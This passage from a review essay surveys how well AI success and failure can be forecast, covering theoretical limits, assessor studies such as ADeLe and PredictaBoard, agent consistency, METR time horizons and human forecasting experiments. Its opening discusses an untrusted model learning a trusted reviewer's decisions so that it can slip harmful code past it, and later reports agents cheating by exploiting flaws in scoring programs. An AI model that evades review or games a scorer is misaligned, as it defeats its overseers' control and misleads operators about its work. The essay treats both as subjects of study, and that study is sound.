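Systems that contradict a forecast seem to be rare unless somebody has a reason to build them. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle to checking them was "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidental failures, but someone trying to get past a checker will not write programs at random. A spammer can keep rewording a message until the filter lets it through. Pérez-Acle also mentions safety schemes in which a trusted AI model reviews code that an untrusted one has written. If the untrusted model could learn how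 the reviewer decides, it could look for harmful code that the reviewer would pass. It would need to defeat only the reviewer in use, not every possible reviewer as Contrary does. Keeping the reviewer's methods secret makes this harder, as does having the reviewer reject anything it cannot understand.

### Yampolskiy's argument about superior intelligence

Yampolskiy claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of an AI system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

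At most, this argument proves that nobody can predict all of the system's decisions. Someone could predict 99 per cent of them without contradiction, because they would still be unable to match the system on the rest. Many decisions are easy to predict because there is only one sensible thing to do. A beginner can predict a brilliant chess player's move when only one is legal, and a passenger can predict that a brilliant driver will stop at a red light.

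It is also doubtful that predicting a decision requires being as smart as whoever made it. Given enough time, a person with a pencil can predict what a calculator will show for the product of two eight-digit numbers, even though the calculator is far faster. A person with a copy of an AI system can predict some of its decisions by running the copy. Yampolskiy could reply that the prediction has to be unaided and as quick as the system. That condition makes the argument stronger, but the argument then doesn't apply to forecasters who have computers and enough time.

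Yampolskiy suggests that a system becomes more surprising as the gap in intelligence between it and the predictor grows. This is a plausible rule of thumb for problems with many good solutions that only an expert would find. It fails as a general measure, because nobody can predict a fair die, which has no intelligence. He himself quotes Arbital, an online encyclopaedia, as saying that an AI less competent than people might be unpredictable to them because it searches among options that people handle badly.

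Yampolskiy also concedes that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, and that overall results are easier to predict than the steps towards them, as in chess. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks one could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligent systems from the values of the people who built them. The physicist Michael Nielsen adds that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities whatever the system's goals are.

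Such limits are more reassuring when people understand the subject well. Arbital expresses confidence that even a very intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry, because the rules of chemistry are well known. It expresses less confidence about human psychology, where people have often discovered surprising ways to influence one another. It is therefore safer to predict that a system cannot open a locked door than that it cannot persuade the guard to open it.

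Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility". This may be true, but it doesn't follow from his proof. A forecaster can know that a system will not do some particular harm without knowing what it will do instead. For example, if a car has a 50 kilometre an hour speed limiter that it cannot alter, a forecaster can know that it will not exceed that speed without knowing which route it will choose.

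### Unpredictable or unprestatable

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, distinguish unpredictable processes from *unprestatable* ones. The roll of a die is unpredictable, but anyone can list its six possible results in advance. In an unprestatable process, nobody can make such a list, because the range of possibilities itself changes in ways nobody can foresee. Their examples are the evolution of living things and some human art. They hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable.

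If a language model chooses from 100,000 tokens and stops after at most 1,000, a programmer can describe the set of all its possible answers in one sentence. There are 100,000<sup>1,000</sup>, or 10<sup>5,000</sup>, answers of the full length alone. Knowing this set hardly helps a user predict whether the next answer will be right, because it includes every true statement that fits within the limit and also every false or dangerous one.

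Stating the possibilities in advance is more useful when there are few of them. The complaint router can choose from only five departments, so a manager can ask what would happen if a complaint went to the wrong one, but nobody can do that for each of 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible texts.

The outcomes of a model's outputs may be open-ended even when the set of possible outputs is fixed. A text affects the world through the people who read it, and people reply to an agent's emails. If Roli and colleagues are right that human creativity is unprestatable, then nobody can list in advance everything that people might do with a model's answers.

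### Limits on outputs and limits on outcomes

The table separates the limits on predicting a system's exact output from the limits on predicting the effects of that output in use.

| Result | Exact outputs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | No error-free method covers every program | The same limit, where the outcome depends on what the program does |
| Computational irreducibility | For some programs, an exact forecast costs about as much as a run | A rough forecast may be much cheaper |
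| Sensitivity | Small unknown differences can change a long output completely | A limit only where those differences change the result |
| Systems that act against the forecast | An announced forecast can always fail | The same limit, if the system can change the outcome |
| Yampolskiy's argument | No unaided person can foresee every action of a smarter system | Little limit where the system's goal and its means are known |

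Some direct evidence suggests that outcomes can be predictable even where theory limits exact forecasts. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Some of these are computationally irreducible cell by cell, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict the large-scale behaviour of such automata with a simpler automaton that left out the small-scale details. Similarly, someone can predict that a motorway will be slow at six o'clock without predicting the path of any vehicle on it.

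Zhou and colleagues make a similar comparison for AI. They rate the reducible uncertainty as very hard to remove from forecasts of everything in the system's surroundings, hard to remove from forecasts of the system's full behaviour, and potentially removable from forecasts of whether the system succeeds. All three kinds of forecast also contain some irreducible uncertainty.

An outcome is easier to forecast than the outputs behind it only if many different outputs lead to the same outcome. A car can be driven in many different ways and still arrive safely, but a reasoning model doing a long calculation with a single numerical answer has much less room for variation, because one changed step can make the answer wrong.

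## Experiments in which programs forecast AI success and failure

An AI system's success or failure may be easier to forecast than its exact behavior, but only experiments can show how well a real forecaster does. In most of these experiments, the forecaster is an assessor trained on the system's past results.

### How researchers build an assessor

Suppose a company wants an assessor for its complaint router. It runs the router on several thousand complaints that a clerk has already sorted, and records a 1 when the router agrees with the clerk and a 0 when it doesn't. These complaints should not come from the router's training data, because the router may do better on that data than on new complaints. The company then describes each complaint by features it can measure before the router runs, such as its length or the number of products it mentions. A learning program finds patterns that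 link these features to the 1s and 0s. The resulting assessor uses the features of a new complaint to estimate the probability that the router will sort it correctly.

The company tests the assessor on complaints held out of its training data. If the company picks these at random, they will be of the same kinds as the training complaints, and the assessor can score well just by learning that the router is bad at complaints about deliveries. In a harder test, the company holds out every complaint about deliveries, so the assessor has to forecast the router's success on a topic missing from its training data.

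In 2022 Lexin Zhou and co-authors trained small language models to forecast when larger GPT-3 models would fail at reformatting data. Rejecting the items with the highest predicted risk of failure avoided nearly half of the failures and lost few correct answers. Also in 2022, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The forecasts were satisfactory on familiar tasks but much less so on novel ones.

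### Describing questions by what they demand

Most early assessors based their forecasts on the wording of a question, and patterns in wording may not carry over from chemistry problems to legal ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by how much it demands of whoever answers it. Its collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

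The study uses 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work has its own scale because ten easy additions are harder to get right than one, although they require no more skill at arithmetic. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. According to the supplement to the version published in *Nature* in 2026, a level l corresponds to a group of 10<sup>l</sup> people with more than a 95 per cent chance of including somebody who gets the answer right, so level 3 corresponds to a group of 1,000.

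In one example puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, a language model, assigned the levels by following written instructions, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's. A nineteenth feature records how hard the answer is to guess, which separates open questions from multiple-choice ones.

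The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10 per cent right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84 per cent. They estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is failure because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

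For more precise forecasts, they trained an assessor for each model using a random forest. This method averages the results of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that used word vectors, lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. Training the demand-based assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

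The table shows each assessor's average AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Test questions | Demand levels | Word vectors | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From tasks kept out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
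| From benchmarks kept out of training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the assessor based on demand levels ranked successes above failures no better than the fine-tuned language model did, though its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Its advantage in ranking was small on new tasks and larger on new benchmarks, where the assessor based on word vectors did slightly worse than chance.

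### What the loss on new tasks costs an operator

An AUROC of 0.839 means that the assessor ranks the failure above the success in about one success-failure pair in six. At 0.747, it does so in one pair in four. The effect of these errors depends on how the operator uses the forecasts. Suppose the operator refuses the cases with the lowest forecasts and accepts losing 10 per cent of the correct answers. If the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width, the operator would avoid about 55 per cent of failures on familiar tasks, 48 per cent on new tasks and 37 per cent on new benchmarks. With the fine-tuned language model, the operator would avoid 28 per cent of failures on new benchmarks.

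A company that trains an assessor on public benchmarks and then uses it for its own paperwork is probably in a situation closest to the last row of the table. To find out, it can check the forecasts on a few hundred of its own cases before relying on them. It can also rate its cases on the 18 scales to see whether the training questions included similar combinations of demands.

The AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. o1 was the most accurate model in the study, yet it was among the harder ones to forecast on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few extremely difficult questions to show where the strongest models fail, and that its 20 benchmarks left many combinations of demands uncovered.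 They expect that better coverage could make forecasts for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones, but this is still a hypothesis.

Some of the predictive power also comes from the way people write tests. In the supplement, an assessor does fairly well with only three features: how unusual the question is, how much work it involves and how easy the answer is to guess. The last feature helps in forecasting exam results because even a weak model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. It helps less when a lawyer asks a model to draft a contract, since there are no options to guess from.

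Other limits would remain even with better questions. Two phrasings of a question usually get the same demand levels, but a model may answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. The programs that graded the answers also made some mistakes, which makes a good forecast look worse than it is.

An assessor trained on right and wrong answers also forecasts only whether a model can do something, but people may want to know what the model tends to do. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a co-author of the ADeLe paper hopes to extend its scales to these tendencies, or propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, uses a prompt's demand levels to train assessors that predict risk before the model generates an answer.

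### Forecasts within a single benchmark

PredictaBoard, the benchmark from Pacchiardi and colleagues that scores language models together with their assessors, gave much weaker results. They trained 12 assessors for each of 41 language models, making 492 pairs. The assessors used only the text of the question, encoded as word vectors or in a similar form. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 11,383 questions on academic subjects.

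Most of the assessors did about as well as a random guess or a constant forecast, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. If an operator could tolerate errors in 20 per cent of accepted cases, the best pairs could still handle a good share of the questions. That share dropped sharply with a limit of 10 per cent, and it was close to zero for every assessor with limits stricter than 5 per cent. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems that the assessors had not trained on. The pairs that did best there were different from the best pairs on MMLU-Pro, so an operator could not have used the MMLU-Pro results to choose them.

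Word vectors gave an average AUROC of 0.805 in the ADeLe study, much higher than here. A likely reason is that ADeLe mixes 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of the questions right in one benchmark and 30 per cent in another of the same size. An assessor that recognises only which benchmark a question comes from has an AUROC of about 0.81.

This is useful to someone with varied work, who can give the model only the kinds of task it does well. It doesn't help a hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters and needs to predict which summaries will contain errors. For that hospital, the PredictaBoard results are probably a better guide to what it can expect from a simple assessor.

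### Agents and repeated runs

These studies mostly concern single answers to exam-style questions. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve things like browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests to an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings.

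Repeating the tasks shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the agent itself. The paper measures this with *outcome consistency*, which for a task with success rate p̂ is (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. If every result were a fair coin toss, the average score would be 0.2, because five tosses are often lopsided by chance.

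Outcome consistency was low for all the models, meaning that agents able to do a task often failed at it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models do not have that setting.

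This limits any forecast made before a run. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in five and nobody can tell beforehand what will differ between attempts, the best possible forecast is a 60 per cent chance of success, even for an assessor with perfect knowledge of the task.

The paper also looks at whether agents can judge their own work. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

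The agents rated their confidence only after finishing each task, so the ratings cannot serve as forecasts when the agents are deployed. On τ-bench, for example, the agent has already issued the refund when it gives its rating. To test forecasting, researchers would have to ask for the rating before the agent starts, or train an assessor on the tasks.

The paper's overall predictability score is based on the Brier score, so it can rise just because an agent succeeds more often.

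Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look less predictable than it is. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. In almost every case, the agents scored higher on predictability with these tasks than with the full set.

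### Forecasts from the length of a task

A much simpler forecast uses a single feature, the time a skilled person would need for the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. The curve can be written as

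chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is the time a person would need, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 10 hours and k is 1. Its chance of success is 50 per cent on a 10-hour task, 80 per cent on a task of two and a half hours and 20 per cent on a 40-hour task. The chance reaches 99 per cent only when the task would take a person about six minutes. A 10-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an operator can safely leave the agent with 10 hours of work. The curve also gives the same forecast for all tasks of the same length, even if one is routine and another depends on something the agent is bad at.

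The result depends heavily on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours, when runs in which the agent cheated counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, when they counted as successes. Cheating here means getting a passing score without properly doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

With k again set to 1, the chance of success on a 20-hour task would be about 36 per cent on the low estimate and 93 per cent on the high one. An operator who wants the work done should count cheating as failure, so the low estimate is more relevant. But it may understate what the agent could do if cheating were impossible, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The high estimate of 270 hours is almost seven working weeks. Few test tasks are anywhere near that long, so this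 estimate also relies on extending the curve well beyond the data.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

An assessor learns from recorded failures, so it can't learn about a failure that never happened in testing. Tests with no failures still limit how common the failure can be. If a system fails independently with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in 10,000 tests is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000, or in general about 3 divided by the number of tests.

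If a popular system is used ten million times, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 3,000 failures. The true rate might be far lower, but the test cannot show that. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it leads to an unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than recording only whether the behaviour occurred. For a specific harmful text, a developer can calculate the probability without waiting for the text to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word fragment. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand would usually look harmless in a single run, but a developer who knows the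 probability can see that slightly worse prompts may exist.

The method then extrapolates from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. On a scale where each step corresponds to taking the square root of the elicitation probability, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given probability falls roughly in a straight line. The researchers extend that line beyond the prompts they tested. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution used for extremes.

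Here is an invented example for a test with 10,000 prompts:

| Elicitation probability of at least | Share of prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Extrapolation |
| About 1 in 3 | 1 in 1 million | Extrapolation |

If the developer ran each of the 10,000 prompts once, the behaviour would probably not appear. But the line suggests that ten million prompts from real users would include about 100 with at least a 10 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, and about 10 with a chance of roughly a third or more.

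The paper makes forecasts of this kind for three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts in deployment. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of those prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once across those prompts. The paper tests its forecasts of behaviour frequency on cases where every test prompt was below the threshold but some prompts in a larger set, standing in for deployment, were above it. This test mostly uses the probability of revealing keywords, because the probability of a whole text tends to be very small.

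The Gumbel-tail method forecast these frequencies effectively even though no test prompt had crossed the threshold. A simpler method assumes that the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. It moderately underestimated the most extreme prompts, so it severely underestimated how many prompts would be above the threshold. A developer using the simpler method could have concluded from the same test data that a behaviour was much rarer than it was.

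The method works only for behaviours that someone has specified in advance. A developer can calculate the chance that a model reveals a particular dangerous recipe, but not the chance of a harm that nobody has thought to describe.

### When use differs from testing

The calculations for rare failures assume that the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are in a language that the tests left out, and the system fails on 5 per cent of those. Ten million uses would then include 100,000 requests in that language and 5,000 failures, more than the supposed upper bound of 3,000. The bound would be valid only for the languages in the tests. Running another million tests in the same languages would tighten the bound without revealing the problem.

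People trying to make a system misbehave also use unrepresentative prompts. If one prompt in a million is dangerous, ordinary users will seldom come across it, but an attacker can search for it and share it with thousands of others. A forecast of failures based on ordinary use would then be far too low.

The ADeLe study kept whole benchmarks out of training, so it measured how accurate forecasts are when the questions change. But those benchmarks were still collections of questions with known answers. They did not cover other kinds of change, such as a customer changing their mind halfway through a conversation or someone reorganising a database after the test. Forecasts could therefore be less accurate for an operator than the study's AUROC of 0.747 suggests.

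Developers can reduce the gap by checking whether the forecasts still hold on records of real use. A new system has no such records until people start using it. A limited release can provide them, but rare failures may not show up in a small group of users.

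## Experiments in which people forecast AI behaviour

Most people deciding whether to use an AI system have no assessor to consult, so they rely on their own judgement, often after trying the system a few times. Several experiments have compared such judgements with what the system did.

### Forecasting answers to school maths questions

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked 911 people online to forecast whether ChatGPT-3.5 had correctly answered multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests. Another 222 people forecast whether a randomly chosen person had. Each participant tried to solve ten questions and, for each one, gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered it correctly. Accurate forecasts earned a small bonus. The people forecasting ChatGPT had watched it respond to three prompts, such as a request for a cover letter,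 but had not seen it answer any of the test questions.

The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the share of human test-takers who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82 per cent of the questions right, compared with 67 per cent for people. But it failed about one question in five at every level of difficulty, so how hard a question was for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would get it right.

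Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find harder. On average they forecast a success rate of 80 per cent, which was close to the real one, but they forecast about 90 per cent on the easiest questions and 65 per cent on the hardest. Between a question that 10 per cent of people got wrong and one that 80 per cent got wrong, their forecasts differed by about 22 percentage points, while the real difference in ChatGPT's success rate was close to zero.

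A forecaster who said "82 per cent" every time would have had a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. Varying the forecast improves the score only if the variation tracks the results. Someone who said 100 per cent for half the questions and 64 per cent for the other half, with no relation to the results, would have scored 0.18. Participants often expressed certainty, with 43 per cent of all forecasts for ChatGPT at exactly 100 per cent.

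Participants' forecasts about people were much more informative than their forecasts about ChatGPT, partly because participants had little information besides the difficulty of each question. Difficulty is a good guide to which questions a person will miss, but it did not help predict ChatGPT's mistakes.

### What one mistake or one success does to trust

In the next part of the experiment, participants forecast the result on a hard question, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different question, and then revised their forecast. A success raised the forecast more if it was on a hard question, and a failure lowered it more if it was on an easy one. By the paper's estimates, a success by ChatGPT on one of the hardest questions raised the forecast about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference between easy and hard questions was only about 5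 points.

It is sensible to judge a person's ability by the difficulty of the questions they get right and wrong. Suppose a strong student gets 99 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80 and 10 per cent. The weak student is then 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy question, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one. The strong student is six times as likely to get a hard question right, but only about 1.2 times as likely to get an easy one right. This reasoning doesn't work for a system that gets 82 per cent of questions right at every level of difficulty. People therefore lost too much trust in ChatGPT after one mistake on an easy question and gained too much after one success on a hard question.

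Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit *human projection*. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the natural tendency to project human-like qualities onto non-human things. According to the overview, conversation in ordinary language contributes to this tendency in a distinctive way, and decades of science fiction have reinforced it.

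People also project their own choices onto AI systems. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants forecast what GPT-4o, told to act on behalf of a human user, would choose in a series of decision problems with no right answer. The average forecast was substantially closer to the average choice people made for themselves than to GPT-4o's average choice. Someone who lets an AI system decide for them may therefore wrongly expect it to choose much as people would.

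In *Human control redressed* (Kandul et al., 2023), participants guessed whether a simulated spacecraft would land safely on the moon, with either an AI or another person at the controls. They were worse at predicting the AI's landings. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe current AI systems as largely unpredictable for humans, especially compared with human performance.

### Trust after a strange mistake

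Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that parents use on the website ParentData. Dewey answers questions about pregnancy and children by picking the closest match from a stock of answers that people have checked. Its answers are mostly very useful, but sometimes it picks an answer to the wrong question.

The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half of the parents saw useless answers that a reasonable person might give after misunderstanding the question, and the other half saw stranger ones. For example, if a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, but a recommendation for baby food is a strange one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

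Parents' estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80 per cent further after strange mistakes than after understandable ones. At the end, 39 per cent of the parents who saw strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw understandable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) had used it, too few to give this comparison much weight.

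The experiment shows that strange mistakes reduce trust more than understandable ones do. Showing that the parents were wrong to react this way is harder, because researchers would have to check whether chatbots that make strange mistakes are as accurate as those that make understandable ones. Dewey is one chatbot that makes strange mistakes and is still usually right.

Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

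### Generalising from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across a wider range of subjects. Participants said how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their forecast. The researchers didn't tell participants which model it was. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to tracking players' positions in a football match.

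For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's forecast for the other. When people did generalise, they did so consistently enough that a program trained on the survey could predict whether a forecast would change, with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance). The program predicted a change 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one.

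People can generalise from a model's answers in a consistent way and still be wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to a question about what Hume thought morality was based on became more confident that the model could tell which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, the one who stabbed somebody or the one who took away his son's games as a punishment. Llama-2 70B got the Hume question right and the stabbing question wrong. It also solved one puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording.

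Such mistakes can make a better model less accurate in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all of mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model correctly answers all 100 it receives, and the second correctly answers 200 out of 300. The second still gives twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm its 100 wrong answers do.

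Vafa and colleagues then tested whether this happens with real models. They used the program to estimate what people would expect of eight models after seeing one answer, and scored how well those expectations matched the models' actual performance, from 0 to 1. A model's score falls when people expect it to succeed on a question it gets wrong, or to fail on one it gets right. When both errors counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. The researchers also calculated the score for a cautious user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure that its answer was right. For this user, the first kind of error counts 99 times as much as the second, and GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

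Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. The evidence that larger models are worse is weak, because the gap of 0.013 comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions and from estimated expectations. A stronger result is that the cautious user's score was poor for all eight models. Because this score weights errors so heavily, it is roughly the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. It was below 0.4 for every model, so people would typically have put the chance that a wrong answer was right at about 60 per cent. Real users may do better, since they usually know which model they are using and have seen more than one answer.

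In Nicholas Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), visitors to his website read a series of questions and give the probability that GPT-4 will answer each one correctly. This is a good way for people to find out how well they know a model, but the players are self-selected, so their scores are weak evidence of how well people in general can predict its answers.

### Easy questions and unnoticed errors

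In the school maths experiment, how hard a question was for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong. But in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and co-authors found that models did make more errors on questions people rated as harder. Both results can be true, since they come from different models and tasks. It is therefore sometimes reasonable to expect an AI system to make more errors on what people find hard, but a forecaster has to check whether this works for the task at hand.

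Even where difficulty helps people predict errors, there may be no level of difficulty at which a model makes none. Zhou and co-authors found that the larger models still failed on some easy questions, so users could not avoid errors by sticking to simple requests. People who checked the models' answers also often accepted wrong ones. This suggests that an operator who cannot foresee errors would also miss many of them when checking afterwards.

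People can also misjudge how well they did when working with an AI system. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which participants answered 20 reasoning questions with ChatGPT's help. They thought they had about 17 right, but the average was closer to 13, which was still about three points higher than that of an earlier group who had worked without AI. Participants judged their scores afterwards, so the study is not evidence about forecasting, but people who don't notice a system's errors will have trouble learning when to expect them.

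### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

The language models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. Dreyfuss and Raux say that their results for ChatGPT-3.5 do not describe the best models. A current model would presumably get nearly all of the same school questions right, so repeating the test with one would show little about whether people can tell when it will fail.

Forecasters may well still judge newer AI systems as they would judge a person, because the habit comes from them and not from the models tested. The harm it does depends on the system. If the same tasks are hard for a new model and for people, the habit will produce good forecasts. If the model can do a week of expert programming but sometimes misreads a simple instruction, the habit will lead people to trust it too much with simple instructions. To find out which is the case, researchers would have to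 repeat the experiments with models from 2025 and 2026, using tasks that those models fail fairly often.

This problem is more pressing with agents, because a user who hands over a long job has to predict how the agent will do on many small steps, including ones too easy for the user to think of as steps. Dreyfuss and Raux quote a 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues, which found that AI agents often had substantial trouble with tasks people find intuitively simple, but could find it easier to do tasks that people consider demanding.

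### Practice

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people learn from experience. In the main version of this experiment, 117 participants saw 60 maths problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each problem they chose either an AI or a randomly selected person to solve it, and then found out whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

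| Who solves the problem | Grade-school problems | High-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 78% | 23% |
| The AI | 66% | 66% |

The best plan was to use people for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones. For about half of the participants, the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. After 60 rounds, 55 per cent of this group chose the best plan, and 34 per cent used the AI for everything. The other participants had the same AI, but the researchers called it a "black box" and removed the human-like features. In that group, 73 per cent chose the best plan and 15 per cent used the AI for everything.

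So practice did not correct everyone, and a human-like presentation made matters worse. But the experiment made learning hard, because participants saw only the result of the option they had picked. Someone who tried the AI on 15 of the grade-school problems and a person on the other 15 would have seen the AI do at least as well as the person about three times in ten by chance. Using the AI for everything was also a small mistake. It would solve about 13.2 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan and 10.1 with people alone.

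The black-box presentation also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which could explain part of the difference. But the effect on whether people used the AI for everything remained when the researchers controlled for these expectations.

### Confidence figures and stated limits

Many systems can show a confidence figure with each answer. It can help only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Rabanser and colleagues found that this is not always true of recent agents. People also have to give the figure the right weight. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate on average, because the radiologists misjudged how much weight to give the predictions.

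A developer could instead tell users in advance where a system works and where it doesn't. In the experiment with 60 problems, participants would have learned more from the four percentages in the table than from all their practice. The researchers did not test this, but a comparison with an earlier version of the experiment suggests that a simple description helps. In that version, which had 309 participants, the researchers identified the two kinds of problem only by colour and examples, and some participants misjudged which kind people found harder. The black-box presentation still made participants less likely to use the AI for everything, but it led more of them to the best plan only in the later version, which labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

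A stated limit works only if users can recognise the cases it describes. Users can easily follow "Don't use this for questions about drug doses". But no limit based on difficulty would have helped with ChatGPT-3.5's maths, because the model failed about equally often on easy and hard questions. Its developer would have had to find some other feature the failures shared, if there was one. Vafa and colleagues suggest testing interfaces that show people where a model does well, and measuring how people's generalisations change.

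### What surveys measure

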